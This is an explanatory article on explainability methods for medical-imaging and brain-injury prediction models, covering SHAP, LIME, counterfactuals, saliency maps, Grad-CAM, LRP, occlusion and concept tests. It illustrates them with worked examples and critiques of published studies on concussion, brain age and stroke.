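Many brain-injury models start from the same kind of table, whose columns may hold the volumes of brain regions, diffusion measures such as FA, or symptom scores. But they combine the columns in ways that nobody can follow. *The performance ceiling*, a 2026 article on predicting recovery from concussion, lists a model by Chu and colleagues that predicts recovery time from eye-movement tests and risk factors, with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.84. The model uses CatBoost, software that adds up the results of many decision trees. Lindskog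 and colleagues reviewed 18 neurology studies, 17 of them on sports concussion, and found that explainability was still limited. Researchers who explain such a model often use SHAP, which gives each input a share of the prediction.

### Sharing a prediction between two inputs

Suppose a model estimates the footballer's risk of concussion from a symptom score and one diffusion measure. Its prediction depends on which of the two it has:

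| Inputs known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average for all athletes) | 0.30 |
| Symptom score only | 0.50 |
| Diffusion measure only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Together the two inputs raise the predicted risk by 0.50, but how to divide that increase between them isn't obvious. If the symptom score is added first, it raises the risk by 0.20 and the diffusion measure then adds 0.30. If the diffusion measure is added first, it raises the risk by 0.10 and the symptom score then adds 0.40. The order matters because, in this model, the two inputs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

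The Shapley value settles this by averaging over every possible order. The symptom score gets (0.20 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.30, and the diffusion measure gets (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. These add up to the full rise of 0.50. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. With M inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

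where S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. The sum covers every such set. The second bracket is the change that input i makes when it joins the set, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They proved that among methods that add up contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up exactly to the prediction, a missing input gets no credit, and an input never loses credit when a model is changed to rely on it more.

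Some older methods lack the last property. Lundberg, Erion and Lee show this with a small example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). One decision tree gives a risk score of 80 to patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 to everyone else. A second tree gives the same scores but adds 10 points for any cough, so cough matters more in it. An older method that follows only the order of the tree's questions gives cough 40 points in the first tree but 25 in the second. Shapley values give cough 30 points in the first tree and 35 in the second.

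The same researchers showed the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise above the average between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also what Shapley values give. This is some evidence that people find the method natural in a simple case, although a brain model may have a thousand inputs.

### What the software calculates

Most models can't run with a missing value, so SHAP software has to fill it in. To estimate the footballer's risk from the symptom score alone, it can take the diffusion measures of other people, combine each person's measures with the footballer's symptom score, run the model on each combination and average the results. These other people are the background group, and the model's average prediction for them, called the base value, is the starting point for the explanation.

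The size of the difference the software must explain depends on the background group. Compared with all athletes, whose average risk is 0.30, the software must explain a rise of 0.50. Among athletes who came to a clinic with a suspected concussion, the average might be 0.70, leaving a rise of only 0.10. The team doctor would probably learn more from the clinic comparison, having already seen that the footballer has more symptoms than a healthy teammate.

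The amount of calculation grows very quickly with the number of measurements. Kropiunig and Sørensen (2025), in *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box*, used 179 brain measurements from 39,625 people in the UK Biobank. The formula would need 2¹⁷⁸ sets for each measurement, a number with 54 digits. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, avoids this by sampling some of the sets and estimating all the contributions together. Researchers can also group the inputs. Kropiunig and Sørensen sorted their measurements into 16 groups, such as the frontal lobe and the ventricles, which cut the number of sets to 32,768 for each group. Grouping makes the explanation less detailed, but short enough for a doctor to read in full.

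Lundberg and colleagues developed Tree SHAP, a much faster method for models made of decision trees. It goes through each tree and tracks what share of all possible sets of inputs would lead to each end point. This gives the exact answer without trying the sets one at a time, and it took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs. When a tree splits on an input that is missing from a set, the original version of Tree SHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.

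### When two inputs carry the same information

If the developers enter the footballer's symptom score twice by mistake, under two different names, the predictions stay the same. Either copy adds nothing once the software has the other, so the two split the credit, getting 0.133 each. The diffusion measure gets 0.233 and moves to the top of the list, although the symptom score contributed more before the duplication.

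The copies' combined credit also falls, from 0.30 to 0.267. With three inputs, the diffusion measure comes first in a third of the orders instead of half. It adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes later, so its average credit rises and the symptom score's falls by the same amount.

Brain measurements overlap in much the same way. A person with a large left ventricle (one of the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) usually has a large right one, and total grey matter includes the grey matter of every region. Ten overlapping measurements can each get a small contribution even if the model relies heavily on the tissue they describe. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that a region is unimportant.

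The split also depends on what "missing" means. The figures above assume that the value of one copy also gives the value of the other. Another approach fills in the second copy from the background group even when the first is known. Under that approach, if the model uses only the first copy, that copy keeps the full 0.30 and the second gets nothing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, and Tree SHAP has a version of each.

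Accounting for links between inputs can give credit to a measurement that the model never uses. Treating the inputs as independent stays closer to the model's arithmetic, but it tests the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with a huge left ventricle and a tiny right one. Kropiunig and Sørensen consider independence unrealistic for brain data and recommend taking the links into account. That makes sense for a researcher studying the brain, but a developer who wants to know what the model used has good reason to treat the inputs as independent. Sarpong and Commey want every study to state which approach it took and what it compared people with, because otherwise a measurement's contribution has no clear meaning.

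### LIME

LIME explains a prediction with a small linear model that imitates the black box for people similar to the patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge. For the footballer, LIME would work like this:

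1. Make many altered copies of the footballer's data, each with some inputs switched off. In a table of measurements, this can mean replacing a value with a typical one.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original. A common formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
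4. Fit a linear model to the weighted copies, limited to a handful of inputs.
5. Present that model's weights as the explanation.

The table of four predictions shows how this differs from SHAP. Suppose a copy with one input switched off counts half as much as the original, and a copy with both switched off counts a quarter as much. The best-fitting linear model then attributes 0.33 to the symptom score and 0.23 to the diffusion measure, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 from SHAP. Its estimate for the footballer is 0.78, slightly below the black box's 0.80. If all four predictions counted equally, the contributions would match SHAP's, but the estimate would fall to 0.75.

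LIME's explanation depends on a weighting rule that someone chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee showed that one set of weights makes the same kind of regression produce Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses those weights. SHAP's explanation may still be wrong for a given patient, and different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction.

A linear model also can't accurately approximate a black box whose predictions bend sharply near the patient. For example, if high diffusivity raises the risk only in athletes with severe symptoms, a single weight for diffusivity will be wrong for many of the copies. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user. A doctor who sees a poor fit would know to ignore the explanation.

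LIME can be very useful to developers checking whether a model relies on shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist messages in online discussion groups, and it classified 94% of new messages correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them from the atheist group. A concussion model that relied on which scanner was used could look equally accurate, and a list of contributions could reveal the problem if the table had a column for the scanner.

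### Asking what would change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of a bank customer who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. The customer can understand this without knowing how the model works. For the footballer, the explanation might be: "If your symptom score had been 10 instead of 30, the model would have rated concussion as unlikely."

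To find a counterfactual, the software searches for a new set of inputs x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the new inputs and y′ is the result the user wants. The distance d measures how far the new inputs are from the person's real ones, x. The software raises λ until the prediction is close enough to y′. To compare inputs with different units, it can divide each change by how much that input normally varies between people. It can also favour solutions that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to understand.

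The search may return nonsense if nobody limits the values it can suggest. For a model that predicted law students' grades, the first search suggested values for race that matched neither category in the data. When the researchers restricted race to the two categories, the search suggested impossible grade averages such as −1.6 and 8.4. A better distance measure produced realistic averages, but the explanations for Black students still included changing their race to white. No student could act on that, but it showed that the model's predictions depended on race. Similarly, "the prediction would change if another hospital had scanned you" is useless to the footballer but would alert a developer that the model was using the hospital as a shortcut.

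Advice for patients needs stricter limits. *ElliCE* (2026) describes software that locks inputs such as historical records and lets others change in only one direction. A concussion model would need to lock the number of past concussions and let age only increase. *Show Me How* (2025) adds that a possible change can still be medically unsound. For example, an algorithm might suggest that a young overweight patient exercise less to reduce a health risk.

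Most brain measurements fail these tests because a patient can't change them directly. *LLM-based feature selection and counterfactual explanations applied to functional connectivity analysis*, a 2026 study of schizophrenia, offers patients counterfactuals that slightly raise or lower the connectivity between pairs of brain regions. These may help a researcher see which connections the model relies on, but a patient can't adjust the connectivity between two regions by a chosen amount.

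Even a change that looks practical may not work, because the software doesn't model cause and effect. In one of the 2017 examples, a woman's diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. That is the score the model would give if the number in the table were different, not a prediction of what would happen to her health if a drug changed her insulin. The calculation also holds everything else constant, while in a real body one change usually leads to others. The footballer's only easy way to lower a symptom score from 30 to 10 by next week is to stop reporting symptoms, which the team doctor does not want to encourage.

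### Reading a SHAP chart

Researchers often show SHAP results for a whole group in a summary plot, also called a beeswarm plot. Each row is one input, with the most influential at the top, and each dot in a row is one person. A dot to the right of the centre line means the input raised that person's prediction, and a dot to the left means it lowered it. The dot's colour shows whether the person's value for that input was high (red) or low (blue).

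Lundberg and colleagues made such a chart for a model that used data from 9,932 people to predict death over the following 20 years. Age was at the top, and its dots changed smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, so the predicted risk rose steadily with age. For blood pressure, most dots were near the centre, but a tail of red dots stretched to the right. Blood pressure therefore made little difference to most predictions but a large difference for the few people whose pressure was very high. A bar chart of average importance would not have shown this.

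Many models add up contributions on a scale called log-odds and convert the total into a probability at the end. A contribution of 1 on that scale raises a 50% risk to 73%, but a 90% risk only to 96%. The reader therefore can't assume that a contribution of 0.3 means 30 percentage points without checking the scale.

The chart also shows no margin of error. Kropiunig and Sørensen's model estimated people's ages from their brain measurements and explained 58% of the variation in age, with an average error of 3.9 years. SHAP would divide an estimate among the inputs whether or not the estimate was right. Kropiunig and Sørensen therefore strongly discourage interpreting a single person's contributions in isolation when a model has only moderate accuracy, and they use SHAP to look for patterns across many people instead.

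SHAP describes how a model's prediction depends on its inputs, not whether those inputs caused the injury. An input can make a large contribution because it reflects the injury, the person's age or the scanner. Some inputs contribute only because they help the model cancel out noise in another input.

### Brain age in former athletes

A brain-age model is trained on many people's scans to estimate age from brain structure. The brain age gap is the estimated age minus the actual age, so a gap of +5 years means the brain looks five years older than the person is. These models tend to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people, and researchers usually correct for this before comparing groups.

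In *Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging Brain Age Investigation in Athletes*, Guay, Charlebois-Plante and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 50 former athletes aged 22 to 73, 44 of them men. All had sustained a concussion at least a year earlier, and 24 had persistent post-concussion symptoms. Because 50 people are too few to train a brain-age model, the researchers used existing models, one for each sex, that another team had trained on scans of 35,474 people. They gave these models 1,118 measurements from each athlete's MRI scan, including the thickness of the cortex in 360 regions.

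The average gap was +2.7 years in athletes with persistent symptoms and −2.3 years in the others, a difference of 4.96 years. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference and used a one-sided test, which gave p = 0.023. A two-sided 95% confidence interval, worked out from their published figures, runs from about 0.1 to 9.8 years, so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

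The gap would be a poor guide to any one athlete. The gap's standard deviation within each group was about 8.5 years, again calculated from the published figures. A cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages would put almost 40% of the athletes in the wrong group. The gap also had no significant link with the athletes' scores for depression, anxiety or cognition.

The study had no comparison group of athletes who had never had a concussion, so it can't show whether the brains of athletes with persistent symptoms looked unusually old or those of the other athletes looked unusually young. The athletes with persistent symptoms also had much higher depression scores and about two years less education. Either difference might be connected with the gap.

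Guay and colleagues then used SHAP to find which measurements most influenced the age estimates. According to the abstract, the most informative measurement in athletes with persistent symptoms was of the third ventricle, in the middle of the brain, and in the other athletes it was the thickness of an area in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove on the side of the brain. A reader could easily conclude that persistent symptoms change the brain around the third ventricle.

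The study's own tests don't support that conclusion. The researchers compared the contributions of the top 15 measurements between the two groups, and none differed significantly after correction for multiple testing. The uncorrected p-value was 0.46 for the third ventricle and 0.80 for the temporal area. Only total grey matter had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and it rose to 0.43 after correction. With 15 independent tests, there is a 54% chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 by luck. Guay and colleagues acknowledge in the discussion that no differences were significant and that the model behaved similarly in both groups, but they mention only the rankings in the abstract.

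The third ventricle ranked first in one group and third in the other, but with overlapping measurements and about 25 people per group, a small shift in the contributions is enough to change the ranking. SHAP also divides up the estimated age, while the study's main finding concerns the gap between estimated and actual age. Athletes with symptoms were 43 on average and the others 47, so adding the average gaps gives estimated ages of about 46 and 45. That leaves a difference of only about a year between the groups for SHAP to explain.

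The chart shows that larger ventricles, a thinner cortex and less grey matter all raised the estimated age, as they should in a model of ageing. This gives some support to the model as a measure of age, but it isn't evidence about concussion specifically.

Guay and colleagues also compared athletes by the number of concussions they remembered, but the paper reports the result inconsistently. The results section gives an average gap of −3.42 years for athletes with five or more concussions and +7.19 years for those with one to four. That would mean brains looked younger in the athletes with more concussions, but the abstract and discussion report that they looked older.

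The labels for the two concussion groups are almost certainly swapped in the results section. Seventeen athletes reported five or more concussions and 33 reported fewer. The figures for the two symptom groups give an average gap of about 0.1 years across all 50 athletes. If the average gap was +7.19 years for the 17 athletes and −3.42 for the 33, the overall average is 0.2 years, which is close to that figure. With the labels as printed, it is 3.6 years. The −3.42 figure also has the smaller standard error, as expected for the larger group.

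With the labels corrected, athletes with more concussions had a gap 10.6 years larger than those with fewer, about twice the difference between the symptom groups. This finding was exploratory and relied on athletes' memories of their injuries. Guay and colleagues note that an earlier study of athletes aged about 20 found no link between brain age and past concussions. They suggest that ageing and concussion may act together. A study that scanned the same athletes over many years could test this.

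In this comparison, the contributions of six of the 15 measurements differed between the groups after correction, including those of the third ventricle and total grey matter. This adds less information than it seems to, because contributions have to add up to the estimated age. If one group has higher estimates, some of its contributions must be higher too. The same would happen if the athletes with more concussions were simply older.

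### A clear explanation of a weak model

SHAP produces an equally tidy chart even when a model has learned almost nothing. In *Screening of biomarkers and machine learning prediction in traumatic brain injury*, Chi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied 144 patients in rehabilitation at 14 Chinese medical centres. They used routine blood tests and hormone levels to predict how severe the injury looked on CT and how well patients did on a short cognitive test. For each outcome, they trained six models, kept the one that did best on patients held back from training, and explained it with SHAP.

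The best models explained 6% of the variation in CT severity and 10% of the variation in cognitive scores. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same held-back patients to choose the best model and to report its performance. A SHAP chart for the CT model shows how it arrived at its predictions, but those predictions leave 94% of the variation in CT severity unexplained.

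IGF-1, a hormone involved in growth and repair, was the most important input in five of the six CT models. This agreement is limited evidence of IGF-1's importance, because all six models learned from the same patients and would have picked up the same chance patterns. In the best model, predicted severity fell and then rose as IGF-1 increased. Chi and colleagues warn against treating the turning point as a target for treatment. They describe their findings as exploratory and say the study can't establish causes. Patients gave blood between one month and two years after their injury, so an unusual hormone level could result from the injury or from later illness.

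A doctor who ignored that warning might conclude that giving progesterone would protect the brain, because the CT model predicted less severe injuries in patients with higher levels of the hormone. Researchers had already tested this in a large trial of patients with severe brain injury, published in 2014, and progesterone did not help them.

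## Explaining a prediction made from a whole scan

SHAP and LIME work well on a table of measurements, but a network that takes a raw scan as input has no such table. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, aligned brain MRI scans to a standard grid of 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, or about 7.2 million. A list of 7.2 million contributions would be useless to a doctor, so researchers usually draw them as a heat map, with warm colours over the voxels that mattered most.

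Suppose a network rates the footballer's scan as probably showing concussion, and the heat map has a red patch over the corpus callosum. Depending on the method used to make the map, the patch could mean that the concussion score would change if those voxels changed slightly, that it would fall if they were missing, or that those voxels alone would be enough to produce it.

### From voxels to a score

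Most image networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over the scan. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as a border between light and dark tissue, and its responses form a new 3D image called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps and so respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The maps also shrink along the way, usually by half at a time. The network combines the last maps into a score F(x) for the scan x.

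During training, software works backwards through the network's layers to calculate how each internal number affects the error. The same calculation can continue back to the voxels, and most heat maps are built from the result. The calculation requires access to the network's internals, which a hospital that buys a commercial tool may not have.

### The plain gradient

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as voxel i gets brighter:

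Eᵢ = ∂F / ∂xᵢ

The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The only assumption is that the network's arithmetic allows it, which is true of almost all deep networks.

However, the gradient measures sensitivity, and a voxel can contribute a lot to a score that is no longer sensitive to it. Suppose a network looks for damage in two patches of white matter, where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (no damage) to 1 (severe damage). It adds them up but never goes above 1, because severe damage in either patch is enough:

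F = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

If the footballer has severe damage in both places, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Slightly more or less damage would leave the score at 1, so both gradients are zero and the heat map is blank over the only two places that produced the score. Researchers call this saturation.

Some developers multiply each voxel's gradient by its brightness, which shows whether the voxel pushed the score up or down. Rahman and colleagues warn that bright voxels can then dominate the map whether or not they matter. Multiplying doesn't solve saturation, because a gradient of zero stays zero at any brightness.

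Integrated gradients, a slower method, does solve it. The software starts from a baseline image, often a completely black one, and changes it into the real scan in small steps. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies by the total change:

Eᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the way from b to x)

In the example, both gradients are 1 until the patches reach 0.5, and 0 after that. Each patch gets an attribution of 0.5, and the two add up to the score. The method needs a forward and a backward pass for every step, and its result depends on the baseline. A black image is a poor baseline for brain MRI because, as Siegel and colleagues point out, zero brightness there means tissue outside the brain or a fault in the image, rather than a healthy brain.

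### SmoothGrad

Raw gradients are noisy, and neighbouring voxels can have very different values for no anatomical reason. SmoothGrad makes N copies of the scan, adds random noise ε to each and averages the gradients:

Eᵢ = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂F(x + εₙ) / ∂xᵢ

Siegel and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each scan and a noise level of 0.1, so each map took 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient. If the speckle were independent from copy to copy, averaging would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5. The method assumes that slightly noisy scans show how the network behaves on scans close to the real one. The noise must be strong enough to reduce the speckle but weak enough not to blur small features.

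SmoothGrad has the same saturation problem as the gradients it averages. In the two-patch example, noise of 0.1 would almost never lower the sum from 2 to below 1, so the map would stay blank. This may matter less in practice, because SmoothGrad reliably found the right regions when Siegel and colleagues tested it on brain MRI.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with the network's last feature maps instead of the voxels. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, describe it as an extension of an earlier method, CAM, that needed a particular network design and often retraining. Grad-CAM works with most convolutional networks as they are. For each feature map Aₖ, the software averages the gradient of the score over all the map's cells to get a weight wₖ. It then adds up the weighted maps at each position p and sets negative totals to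 zero:

wₖ = average of ∂F/∂Aₖ over all cells

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p))

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At one position their values are 4 and 1, so the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the heat map is warm there. At another position the values are 1 and 5, which gives −0.5, but the software shows zero, so the reader can't tell that this position counted against the diagnosis.

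Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as a plain gradient, but its maps are coarse. A network that halves the scan's resolution five times shrinks the grid 32-fold in each direction. On a scan with 1 mm voxels, each cell of the last feature maps is therefore 32 mm wide. The 7.2 million voxels of the standard grid become 6 × 7 × 6 cells, or 252 in all. A lesion 5 mm across would fill about 0.2% of one cell. The software then stretches the map back to the size of the scan and smooths it, so a doctor sees contours that look much more precise than they are.

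Taking the maps from an earlier layer gives smaller cells, but Siegel and colleagues found that this did not reliably put the colours in the right place. They suggest that the method suits photographs better than brain scans. In a photograph, a network can build edges into parts and parts into objects, so its last layer is a good guide to where an object is. Many brain lesions are small groups of unusually bright voxels, which a network may detect in its early layers.

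Several variants are meant to improve the maps. Grad-CAM++ calculates the weights in a more elaborate way to capture small or repeated features. *Brain Stroke Detection and Classification Using CT Imaging with Transformer Models* (Qari and Thafar, 2025) applied it to a network that sorts head CT scans into bleeding, blocked artery and no stroke with 98% accuracy. That figure doesn't measure whether the heat maps are right. Score-CAM avoids gradients. It masks the scan with each feature map in turn and reruns the network to see how the score changes. ResNet-50, a common network design, has 2,048 maps in its last layer, so one explanation takes more than 2,000 runs.

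### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back one layer at a time until it reaches the voxels. Each unit divides what it receives among the units that fed it, and the total stays the same at every layer. In the basic rule, unit i gets a share of unit j's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to what it contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

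where zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j, and the sum over k covers all the units that feed j.

There are several other rules, and the choice affects the map. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2, and it received +3 from input A and −1 from input B. Three common rules divide the 2 differently:

| Rule | Input A | Input B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 | 2 |
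| Positive contributions only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Positive contributions doubled, negative ones subtracted | 4 | −2 | 2 |

All three rules keep the total at 2, so the total is no reason to prefer one of them. Small differences like these can produce very different pictures over dozens of layers. Developers often use one rule for the last layer and another for the middle ones.

LRP takes about as long to compute as a plain gradient and gives a value for every voxel, so its maps look much sharper than Grad-CAM's. But researchers chose the popular combinations of LRP rules largely because they outlined objects neatly in photographs. Siegel and colleagues suspect that these rules favour sharp edges. The sharpest edges in a brain scan are around structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles, which may explain why LRP often highlighted unrelated regions in their tests.

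### Hiding part of the scan

Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. The software hides a region r, runs the network again and records how far the score falls:

E(r) = F(x) − F(x with r hidden)

The result is easy to interpret, but the model has to run once for each region. Covering the standard grid with cubes 1 cm wide takes 19 × 22 × 19 = 7,942 runs, although the software can skip cubes outside the brain. Cubes half as wide would take more than seven times as many. The cubes also don't follow anatomical boundaries, so one might contain part of the hippocampus and part of a ventricle. Some researchers hide whole anatomical regions instead, which is faster and easier to describe to a doctor.

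Occlusion also misses regions that can substitute for each other. In the two-patch example, hiding either patch leaves the score at 1 because the other is enough, so both patches get zero importance. The score falls only when the software hides both at once. A related method, meaningful perturbation, searches for the smallest area whose removal changes the score most, so it can hide several places together. Rahman and colleagues report that this method is slow and can give meaningless results with poorly chosen settings.

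There is also no neutral way to hide part of a brain scan. A black cube is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the cube itself rather than to the loss of the tissue it covers. Filling the hole with average or healthy tissue looks more natural, but then the result depends on whose tissue the software used.

### 3D ReX: which regions are enough?

3D ReX reverses the question and looks for parts of the scan that are enough, by themselves, for the network to give the same answer. Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, describe it as the first such tool for 3D models based on a formal theory of causes. It works as follows:

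1. Run the network on the whole scan and record its answer, such as "stroke".
2. Choose two of the three directions at random and cut the scan once along each, at a random point, to make four boxes.
3. Mask different parts of the scan and run the network on each masked version.
4. If the answer is still "stroke", give credit to the boxes responsible and cut them into smaller ones. Discard boxes that earn no credit.
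5. Stop when the boxes are too small or the search has used up its budget, then repeat with new random cuts and combine the results.
6. Use the combined map to extract a small set of voxels that still produces the answer "stroke".

Cutting in all three directions would make eight boxes, with up to 256 combinations to test at each step, compared with 16 for four boxes. Even with four boxes, the developers describe computing time as a major limitation.

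3D ReX would succeed in the two-patch example, where occlusion failed. If the software masks everything except one patch, the score stays at 1, which shows that one patch is enough for the prediction. But 3D ReX might report only one of the two patches, and a doctor shouldn't conclude that the network didn't use the other. The test also depends only on the network's final answer, so a masked scan can pass even if the network's confidence in "stroke" drops from 98% to 51%.

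Navaratnarajah and colleagues tried the tool on a network that separates stroke patients from healthy people. They used MRI scans from 655 patients and 581 controls, and kept 124 of the 1,236 for testing. The network was right for 97% of those. Stroke was a sensible choice because the researchers could compare each explanation with lesions that experts had already outlined.

The results depended on what the researchers used to replace the masked parts of the scan. With zeros, the explanations largely overlapped the lesions. With patches from a healthy person's scan, the explanations pointed to other parts of the brain. With average brightness, the tool produced nothing the researchers could interpret. The paper shows one patient as an example, whose scan the network classified as a stroke with 98% confidence, and the researchers say a large numerical evaluation still needs to be done.

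The team suggests that the healthy-tissue result may show the network using a complex set of regions, possibly including new clues to the biology of stroke. But the patients' scans came from one public collection and the controls' from another. The team aligned both to the same template, which removes differences in position but not in scanner or contrast. The network could therefore score well partly by recognising which collection a scan came from, and this shortcut might appear in regions far from the lesion. Testing the network on patients and controls from the same hospital would help to show whether it relies on this shortcut.

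### Concepts that a doctor can name

A heat map shows where the network responded but not what it found there. A red patch over a bleed could reflect the blood, the swelling around it or the pressure on nearby tissue. Concept-based methods test for one of these directly. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a network that detects bleeding uses midline shift, in which pressure pushes the centre of the brain to one side. Qari and Thafar list this sign as common in bleeding strokes. The best-known method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), has four steps:

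1. Collect scans that show midline shift and a comparison set that doesn't.
2. Pass both sets through the network and record the values in one of its layers.
3. Fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction from "no shift" to "shift" is the concept vector.
4. For each scan with bleeding, check whether a small step in that direction raises the network's score.

The TCAV score is the share of scans for which the model's score rises. If it rises for 170 of 200 scans, the TCAV score is 0.85. The developer should compare this with the TCAV scores for directions made from random sets of scans, because even a meaningless direction might raise the model's score for about half the scans.

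Rahman and colleagues describe a test of this kind on a network that grades eye disease in people with diabetes. For some grades, the test confirmed that signs doctors use, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, influenced the network's grading. For others, it showed that the network was relying on the wrong signs, which gave the developers a problem to fix.

The method can only test concepts that someone thought of and could illustrate with examples. This works well for head CT, where radiologists have names for many visible signs. The method would be much harder to apply to the footballer's scan, because concussion has no agreed visible signs to collect examples of.

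### Similar past cases

A prediction can also be explained with scans from the network's training data. One approach is to find the training scans that most influenced the prediction. Retraining the network without each scan in turn would measure this influence directly, but it can take too long. Siegel and colleagues trained some of their networks on 36,608 scans, which took about two days per network, so retraining once for each scan would take around 200 years. A method called influence functions uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each scan without retraining.

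During training, a prototype network learns a set of typical image patches, called prototypes, each linked to a real training scan. It scores a new scan by how closely its parts resemble these prototypes, and can show the doctor the matching pairs. A later version links each prototype to several training patches, which makes it easier to see what the patches have in common.

Doctors already compare patients with earlier ones, so an explanation that matches a scan to earlier cases should feel familiar. But scans may match because they came from the same scanner rather than because the patients have the same injury, and for concussion the earlier diagnoses may themselves be wrong.

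### Networks that produce their own reasons

Some networks generate an explanation along with the prediction. Many use attention, in which the network calculates a weight for each part of the scan and relies more on the parts with higher weights. Software can draw these weights as a heat map with almost no extra computation. But developers usually add attention to improve accuracy, and a high weight doesn't prove that a region determined the prediction.

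In joint training, the network learns two tasks together by minimising

prediction error + λ × explanation error

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. The explanation might be a sentence describing the finding. This needs training scans that come with correct explanations, which are scarce for most brain conditions.

A third design splits the work into stages. Rahman and colleagues describe a model for Alzheimer's disease in which one network maps the probability of disease across the brain and a second makes the diagnosis from the high-risk voxels. A doctor can inspect the map between the two stages, although each network is still a black box. The high-probability regions matched places where pathologists found disease-related proteins after death.

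Other networks give a counterfactual explanation by redrawing a patient's scan to show what would change the prediction. For Alzheimer's disease, researchers have built networks that add or remove brain shrinkage, and the explanation is the difference between the original and redrawn scans. For concussion, nobody knows exactly what changes such a network should draw.

### Which methods researchers use

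In the roughly 409 brain-imaging studies that Rahman and colleagues surveyed, CAM-based methods, mainly Grad-CAM, have been especially popular in recent years, while integrated gradients has been used relatively little. Of the 69 representative studies in the survey's table, about 18 used CAM, Grad-CAM or a close variant, 11 used LRP, ten used attention, seven used the plain gradient, seven used occlusion and three used SmoothGrad. Some studies used several methods. Rahman and colleagues picked these studies to illustrate the full range of methods, so the table probably understates how common Grad-CAM is.

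Two older reviews that Siegel and colleagues tallied suggest the same. Grad-CAM and related methods accounted for 23 of 42 uses in brain imaging in one review and 9 of 22 in the other. Rahman and colleagues write that researchers often choose a method arbitrarily, and that post hoc methods are popular partly because the software is free and easy to use.

Brain-imaging studies that use concepts or examples are clearly rare. The review's claim to have found none is slightly too strong, because its own tables include a model of Alzheimer's progression that learns prototypes. It also describes StateViewer, a tool that detects several kinds of dementia by matching a patient's PET scan with the most similar earlier scans.

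### Heat maps and localisation overlays

A localisation overlay is part of a tool's prediction and shows where the tool found an abnormality, although it can look just like a heat map. Developers can make one for bleeding on head CT by training a network on scans in which experts have outlined the blood. The network then estimates the probability that each voxel of a new scan contains blood, and the software colours the voxels whose probability is above a threshold.

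A heat map shows which parts of the scan affected the model's score. Suppose a tool correctly outlines a small bleed just inside the skull. A heat map for the same scan might also highlight the swollen scalp outside it, because the model has learned that the two often occur together. Both pictures would be correct; the radiologist needs the outline to find the bleed, and the developer needs the heat map to discover that the tool might miss bleeds in patients without a swollen scalp.

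On a normal scan, an overlay should be empty, but a heat map usually still has a brightest spot because the software adjusts the colours to each scan's own range. Siegel and colleagues scaled each map and kept only the top 1% of values. If that 1% was taken from the whole standard grid, about 72 cubic centimetres stay coloured, however low the score. They also ignored whether each value was positive or negative, so a region that lowered the score would look the same as one that raised it.

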